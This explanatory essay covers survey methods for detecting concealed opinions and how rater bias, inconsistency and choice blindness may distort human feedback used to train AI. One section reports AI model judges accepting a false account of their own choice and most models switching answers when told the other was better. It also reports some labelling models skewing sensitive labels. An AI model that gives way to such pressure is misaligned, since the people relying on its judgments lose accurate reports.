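*Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 experiments, published between 2017 and 2021, that tried to reduce social desirability bias among adults in Western countries. The experiments used 13 methods. The most common was the list experiment, which worked in 15 of 29 cases (52 percent), gave mixed or unclear results in 8 and failed in 6.

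Zaal and colleagues counted a method as working if most of the answers differed significantly, in the expected direction, from those in the comparison group, so their result doesn't mean that a list experiment has about an even chance of finding the truth. Even a perfect list experiment would fail this test if people had nothing to hide. It would also often fail if the sample were too small, and small samples are common. Blair and colleagues calculate that in 98 of their 264 cases a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth than the list did, because the list was so noisy. But a list experiment that confused people into giving higher counts would pass the test.

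The same caution applies to face-saving questions, the method with the best score, which worked in all 18 experiments. These questions begin with a remark like "some people have altered their behavior, while others have not", or offer a softer answer such as "only when necessary". However, 12 of the 18 experiments come from a single paper, and Bursztyn and colleagues describe the wider evidence on forgiving wording as mixed. People whose true answer is no may also choose the softer answer.

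Researchers call the idea behind this test the "more is better" assumption. If people sometimes hide a discreditable trait but never falsely claim one, the method that produces the highest estimate must be closest to the truth. The assumption is reasonable for direct questions, since few honest taxpayers will tell an interviewer that they cheat. It is much less safe when respondents have to count items, pick a card or compare two answers in their heads.

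### Why a higher estimate can be a worse one

A method can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a person who has the trait but whom the method counts as not having it, and a false positive is the reverse. Let t be the true share of people with the trait, n the share of those people whom the method misses, and f the share of everyone else whom it wrongly counts. Then:

estimate = t × (1 − n) + (1 − t) × f

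The estimate rises if n falls, which is an improvement, or if f rises, which is not. The total alone can't show which of these has happened. Researchers who have records can find out by calculating the estimate twice, once for the people who have the trait and once for the people who don't. Bursztyn and colleagues report these results for the Ugandan firms, where the true rate of evasion was 43 percent:

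| Method | Estimated evasion | Evaders missed (false negatives) | Honest firms counted as evaders (false positives) | Firms classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 9% | 85% | 5% | 60% |
| List experiment | 20% | 75% | 16% | 59% |
| Randomized response | 30% | 65% | 27% | 57% |

Randomized response does best by far under the "more is better" rule, and its total is the closest to 43 percent, but it has the worst record on individual firms. Of every 100 firms, it counts 30 as evaders, of which about 15 are evaders and 15 are honest. It counts 21 more firms than the direct question does, of which roughly 9 are evaders and 12 are honest. Markhof and colleagues attribute the list experiment's false positives to the complexity of the task.

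Höglinger and Jann produced the same effect under controlled conditions in *More is not always better* (2018). They gave about 6,000 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a chance to win two dollars by cheating at dice. In one game, players privately predicted the roll of a digital die and reported whether they had been right. One in six should have won by chance, and Höglinger and Jann calculated from the surplus of winners that about 25 percent had cheated. In the other game, players had to roll a six on a die whose results the survey software recorded. Most players could guess that their reports might be checked, and only about 5 percent cheated. Höglinger and Jann then asked everyone whether they had reported honestly, either directly or by one of three indirect methods.

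The crosswise model, in which people say only whether their answers to a sensitive and a harmless question match, gave an estimate of about 15 percent in both games. In the prediction game this looked like a success, because the direct question had detected almost no cheating. In the other game it was about three times the true figure. The crosswise model correctly identified nearly 30 percent of the cheaters in the prediction game, against 10 percent for the direct question, but in both games it misclassified 11 or 12 percent of the honest players as cheaters. None of the three indirect methods classified people more accurately overall than the direct question. Höglinger and Jann did not test list experiments.

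Most researchers have no records and cannot arrange a game, but they can check a method more easily by asking about things that apply to almost nobody, so that nearly every yes must be an error. *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) did this with a German online panel. When asked directly, no one said they had received a donated organ, and 2 people in 547 said they had had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that is extremely rare in Germany. The crosswise model produced estimates of 8 percent for donated organs and 5 percent for Chagas disease.

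Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the "More-is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (2021), extended this check to list experiments, with 2,607 German students and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel. For three conditions that hardly anyone has, the crosswise model gave estimates between 5 and 15 percent, averaging 11 percent. The list experiments did much better, with an average estimate not significantly different from zero. Only one of their six tests was clearly wrong, estimating that about 10 percent of the Swiss respondents had received a donated organ.

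Wolter and Diekmann traced the crosswise model's errors partly to haste. Two thirds of the Swiss respondents who used it spent less than 90 seconds on six questions that each required them to compare two answers. The harmless questions also contributed to the errors, because the share of people who said yes to them differed from the share expected from the calendar. When they used the actual shares instead, the false positives fell sharply, though some remained in the Swiss survey.

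So false positives are a serious problem for the crosswise model and a less regular one for lists. They occurred in the list data from the Ugandan firms, and in Riambau and Ostwald's list experiment in Singapore, 12 percent of respondents appeared to have received a dinner invitation from the prime minister. In Kuhn and Vivyan's study of the 2017 British election, 13 percent of the sample had not voted. The direct question gave 10 percent and the list gave 14, but the list was closer only because its errors offset each other. It missed 43 percent of the nonvoters, against 27 percent for the direct question, and it counted 8 percent of the voters as nonvoters. Because voters far outnumbered nonvoters, those false positives roughly made up for the nonvoters it missed.

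The same arithmetic could explain the gap between 10 and 22 percent in the hypothetical hiring survey. If nobody concealed anything, the true share would be 10 percent. A list that caught all of those recruiters but also wrongly counted 13 percent of the others would still give 22 percent, since 10 + 0.13 × 90 is about 22. The list in Uganda had a higher false-positive rate. The gap could therefore mean that 12 in every 100 recruiters concealed the value, or that none did.

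### When respondents don't play along

Indirect methods can also err in the other direction, if people give themselves away or don't trust the protection. In Kao and Lust's list experiment in Kenya, Malawi and Zambia, 55 percent of respondents gave away their answers, even though the interviewers had turned their backs and let people enter the count on a tablet themselves. Less educated respondents were more likely to reveal their answers. The interviewers reported that 79 percent couldn't count the items without help. Only 22 percent said the question was too complicated, so asking people whether they understood would have missed most of these difficulties.

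When many people reveal their answers, the list effectively becomes a direct question. The two methods then tend to agree, and a researcher may conclude that nobody was hiding anything. The revealed answers in this study could concern any item on the list, so 55 percent is an upper limit on how often people revealed their answer to the sensitive item. The problem is probably smaller in web surveys, where nobody is listening.

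Elaborate measures to protect privacy can make people suspicious. Coutts and Jann found that fewer than 23 percent of respondents in each of their randomized response groups trusted the method to keep them anonymous, although more than 79 percent said they had understood it completely. John and colleagues found that randomized response made a question seem more sensitive. Some people also refuse to give an incriminating answer when the randomization requires it, because they fear someone will take it literally. In one of John and colleagues' studies, 23 percent of participants had lied about where they were. Direct questioning produced an estimate of 19 percent, and randomized response produced an estimate of minus 26 percent. The negative estimate is obviously wrong, but fewer refusals would have produced a believable estimate that was still too low.

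### Why do list experiments find so little hidden prejudice?

Individual studies of prejudice disagree. In a 1994 American study, list experiments suggested that people underreported prejudice by about 10 points on policy questions. On more personal matters, such as interracial dating or a black family moving in next door, they seemed to overreport it by about 10 points. Lax, Phillips and Stollwerk found no detectable bias in answers about same-sex marriage, but Coffman, Coffman and Ericson concluded in 2017 that surveys substantially underestimate anti-gay sentiment. An average near zero could therefore mean either that there is little distortion or that errors in opposite directions cancel out.

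Perhaps most people who hold these prejudices admit them. Respondents to an anonymous survey have little to fear, and Blair and colleagues think people may hold the views they report, at least on the narrow questions that researchers have tested. Braghieri's students adjusted their answers for an audience of classmates, but that doesn't show that people do so without one. This is the simplest explanation, but the evidence for it comes from the list experiments themselves.

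Norms may also run in opposite directions in different groups. Some people may hide their hostility to immigrants from a liberal interviewer, while others exaggerate theirs because their friends expect it, and the average would then show neither bias. Researchers have reported this second kind of norm for nativism in the United States and anti-immigrant sentiment in Japan. But testing the idea properly takes very large samples. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference in prevalence between two groups only if it exceeds 20 percentage points, so most studies of prejudice could not have detected opposing biases.

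People may also deceive themselves. A list experiment hides people's answers from researchers but not from themselves, so the direct question and the list would then give the same estimate, and both would be too low. No list experiment can rule this out, because the two estimates would also agree if people were answering honestly. Tests of implicit attitudes, which infer associations from people's quick reactions, don't settle the matter either. Many psychologists regard implicit attitudes as different from the ones people can report, so these tests may not measure the attitude the survey asked about.

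The remaining possibility is that the list method conceals a large bias. For race, noise alone is a poor explanation, because if lists work as intended, the interval in the meta-analysis allows average underreporting of only about 2 points. For religion and sexual orientation, it allows 7 or 8. False positives would raise the list estimates and make people seem to hide more prejudice than they do, so to conceal a large bias, lists would have to push people's counts down.

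Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024), in *A Scent of Strategy*, may have found an example of this. In a 2020 web survey, they asked 1,965 Spaniards how many groups on a list they felt antipathy toward. The list consisted of labor unionists, multimillionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and half the sample also saw "immigrants". The average was 2.183 without "immigrants" and 2.308 with it, which implies that 12 percent felt antipathy toward immigrants, but 16 percent said so when asked directly.

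The overall result is another null, but the estimates differ by political leaning. Among people in the political center and on the right, the list estimate was about 8 points higher than the direct one, as one would expect if some were hiding their views. Among people on the left, 5 percent expressed antipathy when asked directly, but the list estimate was minus 11 percent. Adding an item to a list can't reduce the number of other items that truly apply, so unless the negative estimate is due to chance, some of these respondents must have changed their answers to the other items.

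Rinken and colleagues suggest that people who strongly reject prejudice found the list uncomfortable because it gave them no way to say so. A leftist who dislikes drug dealers and multimillionaires would truthfully answer two, but someone might suspect that one of the two was immigrants. Answering one or zero makes that suspicion less likely. This undercount offsets the honest count of someone who does feel antipathy. If the list had given 5 percent for the left, the same as the direct question, the estimate for the whole sample would have been about 20 percent, which is 4 points above the direct answer. The actual estimate was 4 points below it.

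The evidence for this explanation is thin. The negative figure for the left is statistically significant only at the 90 percent level, and the 8-point difference in the rest of the sample isn't significant. But unlike widespread honesty, it explains why Ehler and colleagues found, in a separate meta-analysis, that list experiments do worse the more sensitive the question is. If people were hiding things and the method worked, list experiments should do better on more sensitive questions.

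More than one of these explanations could be true, and the data don't show how much each contributes. It seems unlikely that anonymous surveys miss a large amount of conscious prejudice on the questions researchers have tested, because deflated answers would have to cancel it out in study after study. This judgment doesn't cover self-deception, untested questions, or surveys in which people fear for their jobs.

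The recruiters are in that last position, so the averages for prejudice may not apply to them. Still, a gap of 12 points is larger than any average Blair and colleagues found for prejudice, so the company should suspect its list as well as its recruiters. It could run a second list whose extra item applies to nobody, as Wolter and Diekmann did. If that list also produced a figure well above zero, the company would know that at least part of the 12 points came from the method. If it produced zero, the company would have ruled out some kinds of confusion, but it still couldn't check any individual recruiter's answer.

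## Is the human feedback used to train AI distorted in this way?

People paid to rate AI answers have reasons to misreport sensitive values, but whether they do is unknown. An experimenter could promise anonymity to a random half of the raters, or run a list experiment on the values behind their ratings, but nobody appears to have published such a study. The claim that concealment distorts training data is therefore inferred from surveys on other subjects. Those surveys found large distortions where people feared punishment and little hidden prejudice where they didn't.

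Researchers have shown that ratings are often unstable, which is a separate problem from raters hiding their opinions. A rater may have no opinion, or may form one while reading the question.

### Hidden opinions and missing opinions

The hypothetical hiring company shows how the two problems differ. Suppose it trains its assistant on recruiters' choices between a neutral shortlist and one that leans toward the team's own national origin. Of every 100 recruiters, 22 prefer the leaning shortlist, but 12 of them hide this and choose the neutral one, so the leaning shortlist gets only 10 percent of the recorded choices. Now suppose that a fifth of all recruiters, drawn in equal proportion from those who would choose each shortlist, don't care and choose at random. The leaning shortlist's share rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 percent, and its relative score under the RLHF formula rises from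 −2.2 to −1.5.

Concealing a minority view pushes its measured share toward zero, and random choices push it toward 50 percent. In this example the errors partly cancel, so the company happens to get fairly close to the true 22 percent. If nobody had concealed anything and the true share were 10 percent, the same random choices would also produce 18 percent, and the company might mistake choices made out of indifference for evidence of prejudice.

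Asking again would help the company identify the random answers, but a recruiter who wants to look fair will probably give the same safe answer every time.

### Ratings that don't hold still

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts ratings into four types. Its examples come from PRISM, a dataset for which people chatted with language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person scored the same reply more than once.

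| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
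| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply condemning people who lead insurrections got 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues tell the types apart by checking for consistency. A score that changes from one day to the next suggests a non-attitude, and one that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference. If a rater's choice depends on which answer comes first, the rater may be taking shortcuts. Raters should also take similar positions on different items that involve the same value. None of these tests detects raters who understand the question differently. Two raters can both be consistent even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative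 and the other takes it to mean comforting.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had scored two very similar items. In 136 of them (20 percent), the scores differed by at least 15 points. But in more than half of those, the two replies were not identical, so one may have deserved the higher score. Only 44 cases involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts provide little evidence about values, because 18 of the cases were greetings, thanks and other small talk, and only 4 involved contested values. None of those 4 was classified as a non-attitude. An item's subject also influenced the classification, since the researchers usually called an answer a non-attitude when they couldn't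 imagine anyone having a preference about the item.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to the judgments that matter for safety. In it, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and in 17 percent of the comparisons a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. In four other pairs one prompt was clearly worse, yet in 8 percent of the comparisons the rater scored it as less harmful by more than 15 points. These results come from only seven pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

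Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors from raters' inconsistency don't average out. For each rater, they measured how much scores varied within each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. The half of raters with lower ratios, whom they regard as more consistent, gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the raters with high ratios flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

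That figure probably overstates the damage done by unstable opinions. The ratio measures how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on a theme, not whether the rater changes their mind about a single prompt. Someone who distinguishes mild requests about self-harm from severe ones will look less consistent than someone who rates them all near 100. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter. Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts. An appendix describes simulations with samples of five raters, in which 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent raters took part and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 percent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

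The study doesn't test whether raters conceal their values, and its remedy of removing inconsistent raters could increase the influence of those who do. For example, a rater might mark every crude joke as harmful because the developer seems to expect that. This rater would pass the consistency tests and count as having a genuine preference. The consistent raters' stricter scores could reflect firm convictions or a habit of choosing the safer answer.

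Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items to test for instability would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer could test for concealment in the same project by telling a random half of the raters, truthfully, that nobody can link their scores to their accounts. If each rater gave one judgment, this test would need about 1,000 raters in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 14 percent.

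### Choices that people don't recognize

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for the alternative. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and the researchers sometimes handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice and explained a choice they had never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. In four of the comparisons, the page asking them to explain their choice showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants didn't report 91 percent of the 200 swaps.

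One participant, for example, chose an answer that attributed Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the brightness of Venus. The next page showed the answer the participant had rejected, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91 percent may include swaps that people noticed, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that they had not picked that answer. Some people wrote explanations that fitted their original choice, and 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them never objected during the task but described the trick in a later questionnaire. The page also showed only one answer, so participants had to remember the wording of an unfamiliar text they had just read.

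The swap came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choice, which a reward model would learn from, was wrong. But it suggests that many raters weren't strongly committed to their choices. Wu also found that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent, which is more direct evidence of noise.

Wu then flipped labels at random to see how much noise a reward model can tolerate. Depending on the model, flipping between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Developers could easily miss the problem, because flipping 10 percent of the labels reduced accuracy on separate test comparisons by less than one percentage point. Errors in close comparisons did much more damage than errors in clear ones.

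Concealment could be even harder to detect from test scores. Wu left the test labels unchanged, so the damage eventually became visible. If raters distort their answers in both the training and test data, a reward model that copies the distortion will score well.

The swaps provide no evidence about concealed values, because participants had little reason to hide which account of Lucifer's name they preferred. The nine participants who described the trick only afterwards may have been reluctant to contradict the researcher, or they may equally have become suspicious only when they reached the questionnaire.

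### What should a driverless car do?

There is more evidence on how people answer questions about AI's values than on how they rate its output. The best-studied question is whom a driverless car should save when it can't save everyone. The Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at MIT, collected about 40 million decisions from more than 2 million people. Visitors chose between two possible accidents that differed in up to nine ways, including the number, age, sex and social status of the victims. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each difference mattered. People tended to save the young over the old, women over men and people of high status over people of low status.

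Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors had no way to say that such features shouldn't count. They asked people in the United States and Britain simplified versions of the questions and gave a random part of the sample a third option, to treat both groups equally. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 88 percent chose to save women, but 98 percent of those given the third option chose equal treatment.

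This is a large change, but it isn't evidence that anyone was hiding a view. A person who thinks sex is irrelevant but has to choose between men and women will still pick one, and even a slight leaning will look like a firm preference. The same can happen when raters must choose the better of two AI answers.

The Moral Machine team (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues) pointed out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the wording of the new option might have influenced people. The other two options mentioned killing, while "treat equally" sounded harmless and may have seemed the socially desirable answer. Bigman and Gray had also tried a blunter wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, this wording lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points. Support was still high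 for most features, including sex (93 percent) and social status (85 percent).

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to state how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. These visitors again showed a strong preference for saving younger people, whereas about 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted the car to treat children and the elderly equally. The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have kept some answers close to those choices. But for several other features, the most common answer was the midpoint.

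The sliders clearly contradicted the choices only for social status. People's choices favored those of high status, but they said they preferred equal treatment. Awad and colleagues interpret this as an implicit bias that people would probably not want a car to act on. Another possible explanation is that people concealed their preference when setting the sliders. Someone who favors executives over the homeless can express that preference less openly by choosing between accidents that differ in several ways than by setting a slider labeled with social status. The data can't distinguish these explanations.

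Developers who add a neutral option also have to decide how to interpret it. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Across 15 questions, people who had to choose gave 83 percent of their votes to the more popular patient. Another group could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 30 percent of their answers. Leaving out the coin flips raises the popular patient's share in that group to 89 percent, and counting each flip as half a vote for each patient lowers it to 77 percent, so neither rule reproduces the 83 percent. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the coin flips would have been votes for the more popular patient had people been forced to choose. People who flipped a coin apparently often had a leaning but preferred not to decide.

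*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports, based on more than 10,000 decisions in seven studies, that answers about driverless cars also depend on how long people have to think and whose place they imagine themselves in. People who imagine themselves as the passenger are more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, and those who imagine themselves as the pedestrian are more willing to sacrifice the passenger.

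### Would people really sacrifice themselves?

At least one study has used an anonymity method on this question. In several experiments by Mayer and colleagues, reported in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, many people said that a car should sacrifice them to save a larger group. Because this answer sounds noble, the researchers used their fifth and last experiment to test whether people meant it. They asked 1,380 online panelists to imagine being a pedestrian in the path of a driverless car with five passengers. One group said directly whether the car should sacrifice the passengers to save the pedestrian. The others answered using the crosswise model, with the same kind of statement about birthdays that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

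When asked directly, 41.0 percent of people chose to save themselves, compared with 40.1 percent under the crosswise model, which kept their answers private. If some people had claimed to be self-sacrificing only to look good, the private figure should have been higher. The standard errors were 2.3 and 2.4 points, so the experiment can't rule out that about 6 percent of people hid a wish to save themselves, but it makes a much larger effect unlikely.

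The crosswise model's known weakness does not easily explain this result. Half of the indirect group saw a statement about being born in November or December, and the other half saw one about being born between January and October. If people had favored one answer button, the two halves would have given different estimates, and they didn't differ significantly. This check misses people who answer at random, but their answers would have raised the 40 percent and made people look more selfish in private than they were.

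Developers can learn something useful from the experiment about how people answer one moral question in an anonymous survey. Participants had little to lose by admitting that they wanted to live, and many did. A paid rater judging a joke about immigrants may feel more pressure. Even an honest opinion about an imaginary accident may not predict which car a person would buy.

### Answering on behalf of society

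People can also give a misleading answer without hiding anything, if they think the question is about other people's views. *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021) reports signs of this in an experiment with 529 people, mostly university students in seven countries. Participants saw accidents in which a driver had saved one group and sacrificed another, and rated the driver's decision from one to five stars. Some believed the driver was human and others believed it was an AI system, but the AI driver's ratings were no worse. When the researchers asked directly whether it was acceptable for AI and experienced human drivers to make ethical decisions, however, agreement was 0.66 stars lower for AI.

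Caro-Burnett and Kaneko call the star ratings an indirect method, but the ratings don't hide each person's answer the way a list experiment does. The two methods also measure different things, since a person can approve of a particular decision and still object to letting machines make such decisions.

To find out why people objected, the researchers varied the wording of the direct question. The plain version produced a gap of 0.80 stars between AI and human drivers. The gap fell to about 0.38 when the question asked for people's personal opinion "regardless of what society may think", and was 0.82 when it asked what society thought. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko conclude that people had answered the plain question largely on behalf of society. But they didn't separately analyze how the wording affected answers about human drivers, so part of the change may come from a general tendency to agree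 more when asked for a personal opinion.

If they are right, a developer who asks whether some AI behavior is "acceptable" may be collecting guesses about public opinion. Such guesses can be badly wrong, as when the Saudi men underestimated their peers' support for women working. Asking a clearer question would fix this more easily than offering more anonymity.

The study also gives a small hint that fear affected some answers. In early trials, the researchers interviewed people who had approved of killing a larger group to save a smaller one. A few hadn't understood the task, but more admitted that they hadn't answered truthfully because they were afraid of being monitored. The researchers don't say how many people this was, and it isn't obvious why fear would lead to that answer. But these admissions suggest that people may distrust even a survey about imaginary cars.

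### Can language models stand in for people?

Language models learn from human writing and human ratings, and they have a social desirability bias of their own. A developer who doubts people's answers therefore can't avoid this bias just by asking a model to simulate them. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues reported that language models show human-like social desirability bias in surveys of the "Big Five" personality traits. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) addresses the same bias in simulated survey samples, in which a model answers as if it were many people with different backgrounds.

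The remedies for human concealment don't work on simulated respondents. A simulated recruiter has no job to lose, and a list experiment can't recover a real person's value from its answers because no real person is giving them. Researchers can only check a simulated sample against real people, and if they use a direct survey, the simulation will look most accurate when it reproduces the survey's errors, including whatever the respondents concealed.

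Developers and social scientists also use models to label text in place of human raters. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tests this on tasks such as identifying hate speech and political stance, and describes three recurring errors. Some models avoid harmful labels and so undercount hateful content, others apply those labels too often, and a model may drift toward a neutral answer on political questions. Because the errors differ in direction, no single correction would suit every model. A model can also have good average accuracy while systematically getting one sensitive label wrong.

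Model judges can be unstable too. Wu told 15 models, most of them older than today's best, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of cases. Some models relied on their earlier written reasoning to catch the mistake. When its first response gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from under 2 percent to 52 percent. Wu also tried describing each model's choice correctly, but saying that the other answer was much better and asking the model to reconsider. The median model then switched in 91 percent of cases. A model judge may repeat a developer's opinion if it appears in the instructions.

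Models also show a gap between the values they state and the values their choices imply. Mahajan and colleagues (2026) and Chupilkin (2026) found that the size of this gap depends on how researchers ask the questions. A simulated public could therefore appear to show such a gap even if the people it represents do not.

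## What are the costs of aligning AI with stated values?

According to the main arguments for stated values, what people are willing to say is a good basis for deciding how a machine should treat others, even when it is an imperfect guide to what the speakers privately want. These arguments don't depend on everyone reporting sensitive values candidly.

### Values that people can read and dispute

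A written rule is easier to argue against. In RLHF, nobody has to state the values, which are implicit in a mass of comparisons. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can read, cite and argue with a written constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) likewise prefers clear principles to the opaque choices of crowdworkers, because the public can debate the principles. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a similar reason for publishing that document.

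In the hiring example, the company could publish a rule that national origin doesn't count. A rejected applicant could then challenge a shortlist that seemed to break the rule, and a recruiter who had endorsed the rule would have to explain any exception. If the company had only inferred a value from past shortlists or a list experiment, the applicant would have less to challenge, because no recruiter would have endorsed the value and nobody would have to defend it.

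### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

Stating a value in public may also change it for the better. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) sets out this argument in its account of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In a public debate, people can't defend a policy by saying only that it benefits them, so they have to appeal to the common good, even if they don't mean it. The argument also assumes that people who keep appealing to the common good eventually come to care about it.

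Elster later called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity (*Publicity*, 2005) explains how it is supposed to work. An audience expects speakers to give general reasons, which filters out openly selfish ones. It also expects consistency, so a speaker who defends a principle and then drops it when it becomes inconvenient looks opportunistic. The speaker may start to believe the principle to reduce the discomfort of saying one thing and believing another. A recruiter who tells colleagues that every applicant deserves an equal chance might therefore become fairer.

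The philosopher John Rawls gave a different reason for restraint in public argument, holding that people who justify the use of political power should appeal only to reasons that all citizens can reasonably be expected to accept. He also wanted principles of justice to be public, meaning that they must not depend on people's ignorance of them. Rawls was writing about political institutions, but the second requirement is easy to apply to office software. A company that trained its assistant on a concealed preference for the team's own national origin would have trouble telling applicants about it.

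When a recruiter's answer hides a preference for their own group because coworkers would disapprove, Blair and colleagues would count it as sensitivity bias, which survey researchers try to eliminate. Elster could instead count it as the first step toward a better preference. His mechanism requires an audience, so a developer who collects stated values in an anonymous survey gets more candid answers but loses most of the civilizing effect.

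The evidence that audiences civilize people is mixed. According to the Stanford entry, Nina Eliasoph found that activists talked about justice and the common good in private but used more self-regarding arguments in public. Daniel Naurin found a similar pattern among industry lobbyists in the European Union. Elster himself doubted that reducing discomfort produces preferences that are really a person's own. He also noted that people often choose whichever theory of the common good favors them. For example, a recruiter who can't say "I prefer people like me" can say that a team works best when its members share a background.

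### The person one wants to be

A statement may also express what a person wants to want. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's other desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it. If the addict says "I don't want to take it", the statement poorly predicts what they will do, but it expresses the desire they identify with.

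Some recruiters who conceal their preference may be in this position. They notice that they feel more comfortable with applicants from their own country, wish they didn't, and say that origin shouldn't count. Others are content with the preference and say the same thing to avoid trouble. A list experiment would count both groups as agreeing with the sensitive statement if they answered it according to their first-order preference.

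People may also judge differently depending on their role. The philosopher Mark Sagoff once asked his students about a ski resort that Disney had planned for Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many more of them would have visited the resort than the wilderness, yet nearly all thought building it would be wrong. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argued that people who mostly watch comedies on television may still want the law to support more serious programs. On this view, people choose for themselves as consumers and speak as citizens about what everyone should have, so neither the choice nor the statement is false.

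Elster explains that the difference matters morally because a consumer's choice deserves deference to the extent that it affects only that consumer, while a citizen's choice affects other people, who may legitimately object to it. Choosing whom to shortlist is clearly a citizen's choice in this sense. The distinction supports stated values much less when a chatbot user chooses between a long answer and a short one, because that choice affects hardly anyone else.

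### A constitution drafted by the public

The best-documented attempt to train a model on the public's stated values is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how it worked.

They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and aimed for a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools didn't let them balance the sample by race. They admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it, because pilot participants without this background submitted many confused or irrelevant statements.

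Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers started with 21 statements they had written, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on each statement, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed statements that were duplicate, irrelevant, unintelligible or hateful, which left 275.

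To select from these, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers then estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with it, and multiplied the two:

consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

The cutoff was about 0.723, so a statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would score 0.72 and just miss it. In the raw data, one group was nearly twice as large as the other. If everyone in the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one had backed a statement, it would have had about 86 percent support overall but a score of 0.60.

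The formula therefore protects a minority from rules it dislikes, but it doesn't help that minority add rules of its own. A statement supported by everyone in the smaller group and 30 percent of the larger group would score 0.30. The constitution also doesn't include views on which the groups disagreed, such as "prioritize the interests of the collective" and its individualist counterpart. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticizes the project for offering no formal guarantees and suggests treating the selection of principles as an election with several winners, a problem that voting theorists have studied in detail.

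The researchers chose the cutoff to get 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution had 95 and they feared that a very different document might disrupt training. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The resulting 75 principles shared about half their concepts with Anthropic's list. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior than prohibited bad behavior.

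Huang and colleagues then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post about the project, calls this difference clear but small. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, and the other model declined to give a view.

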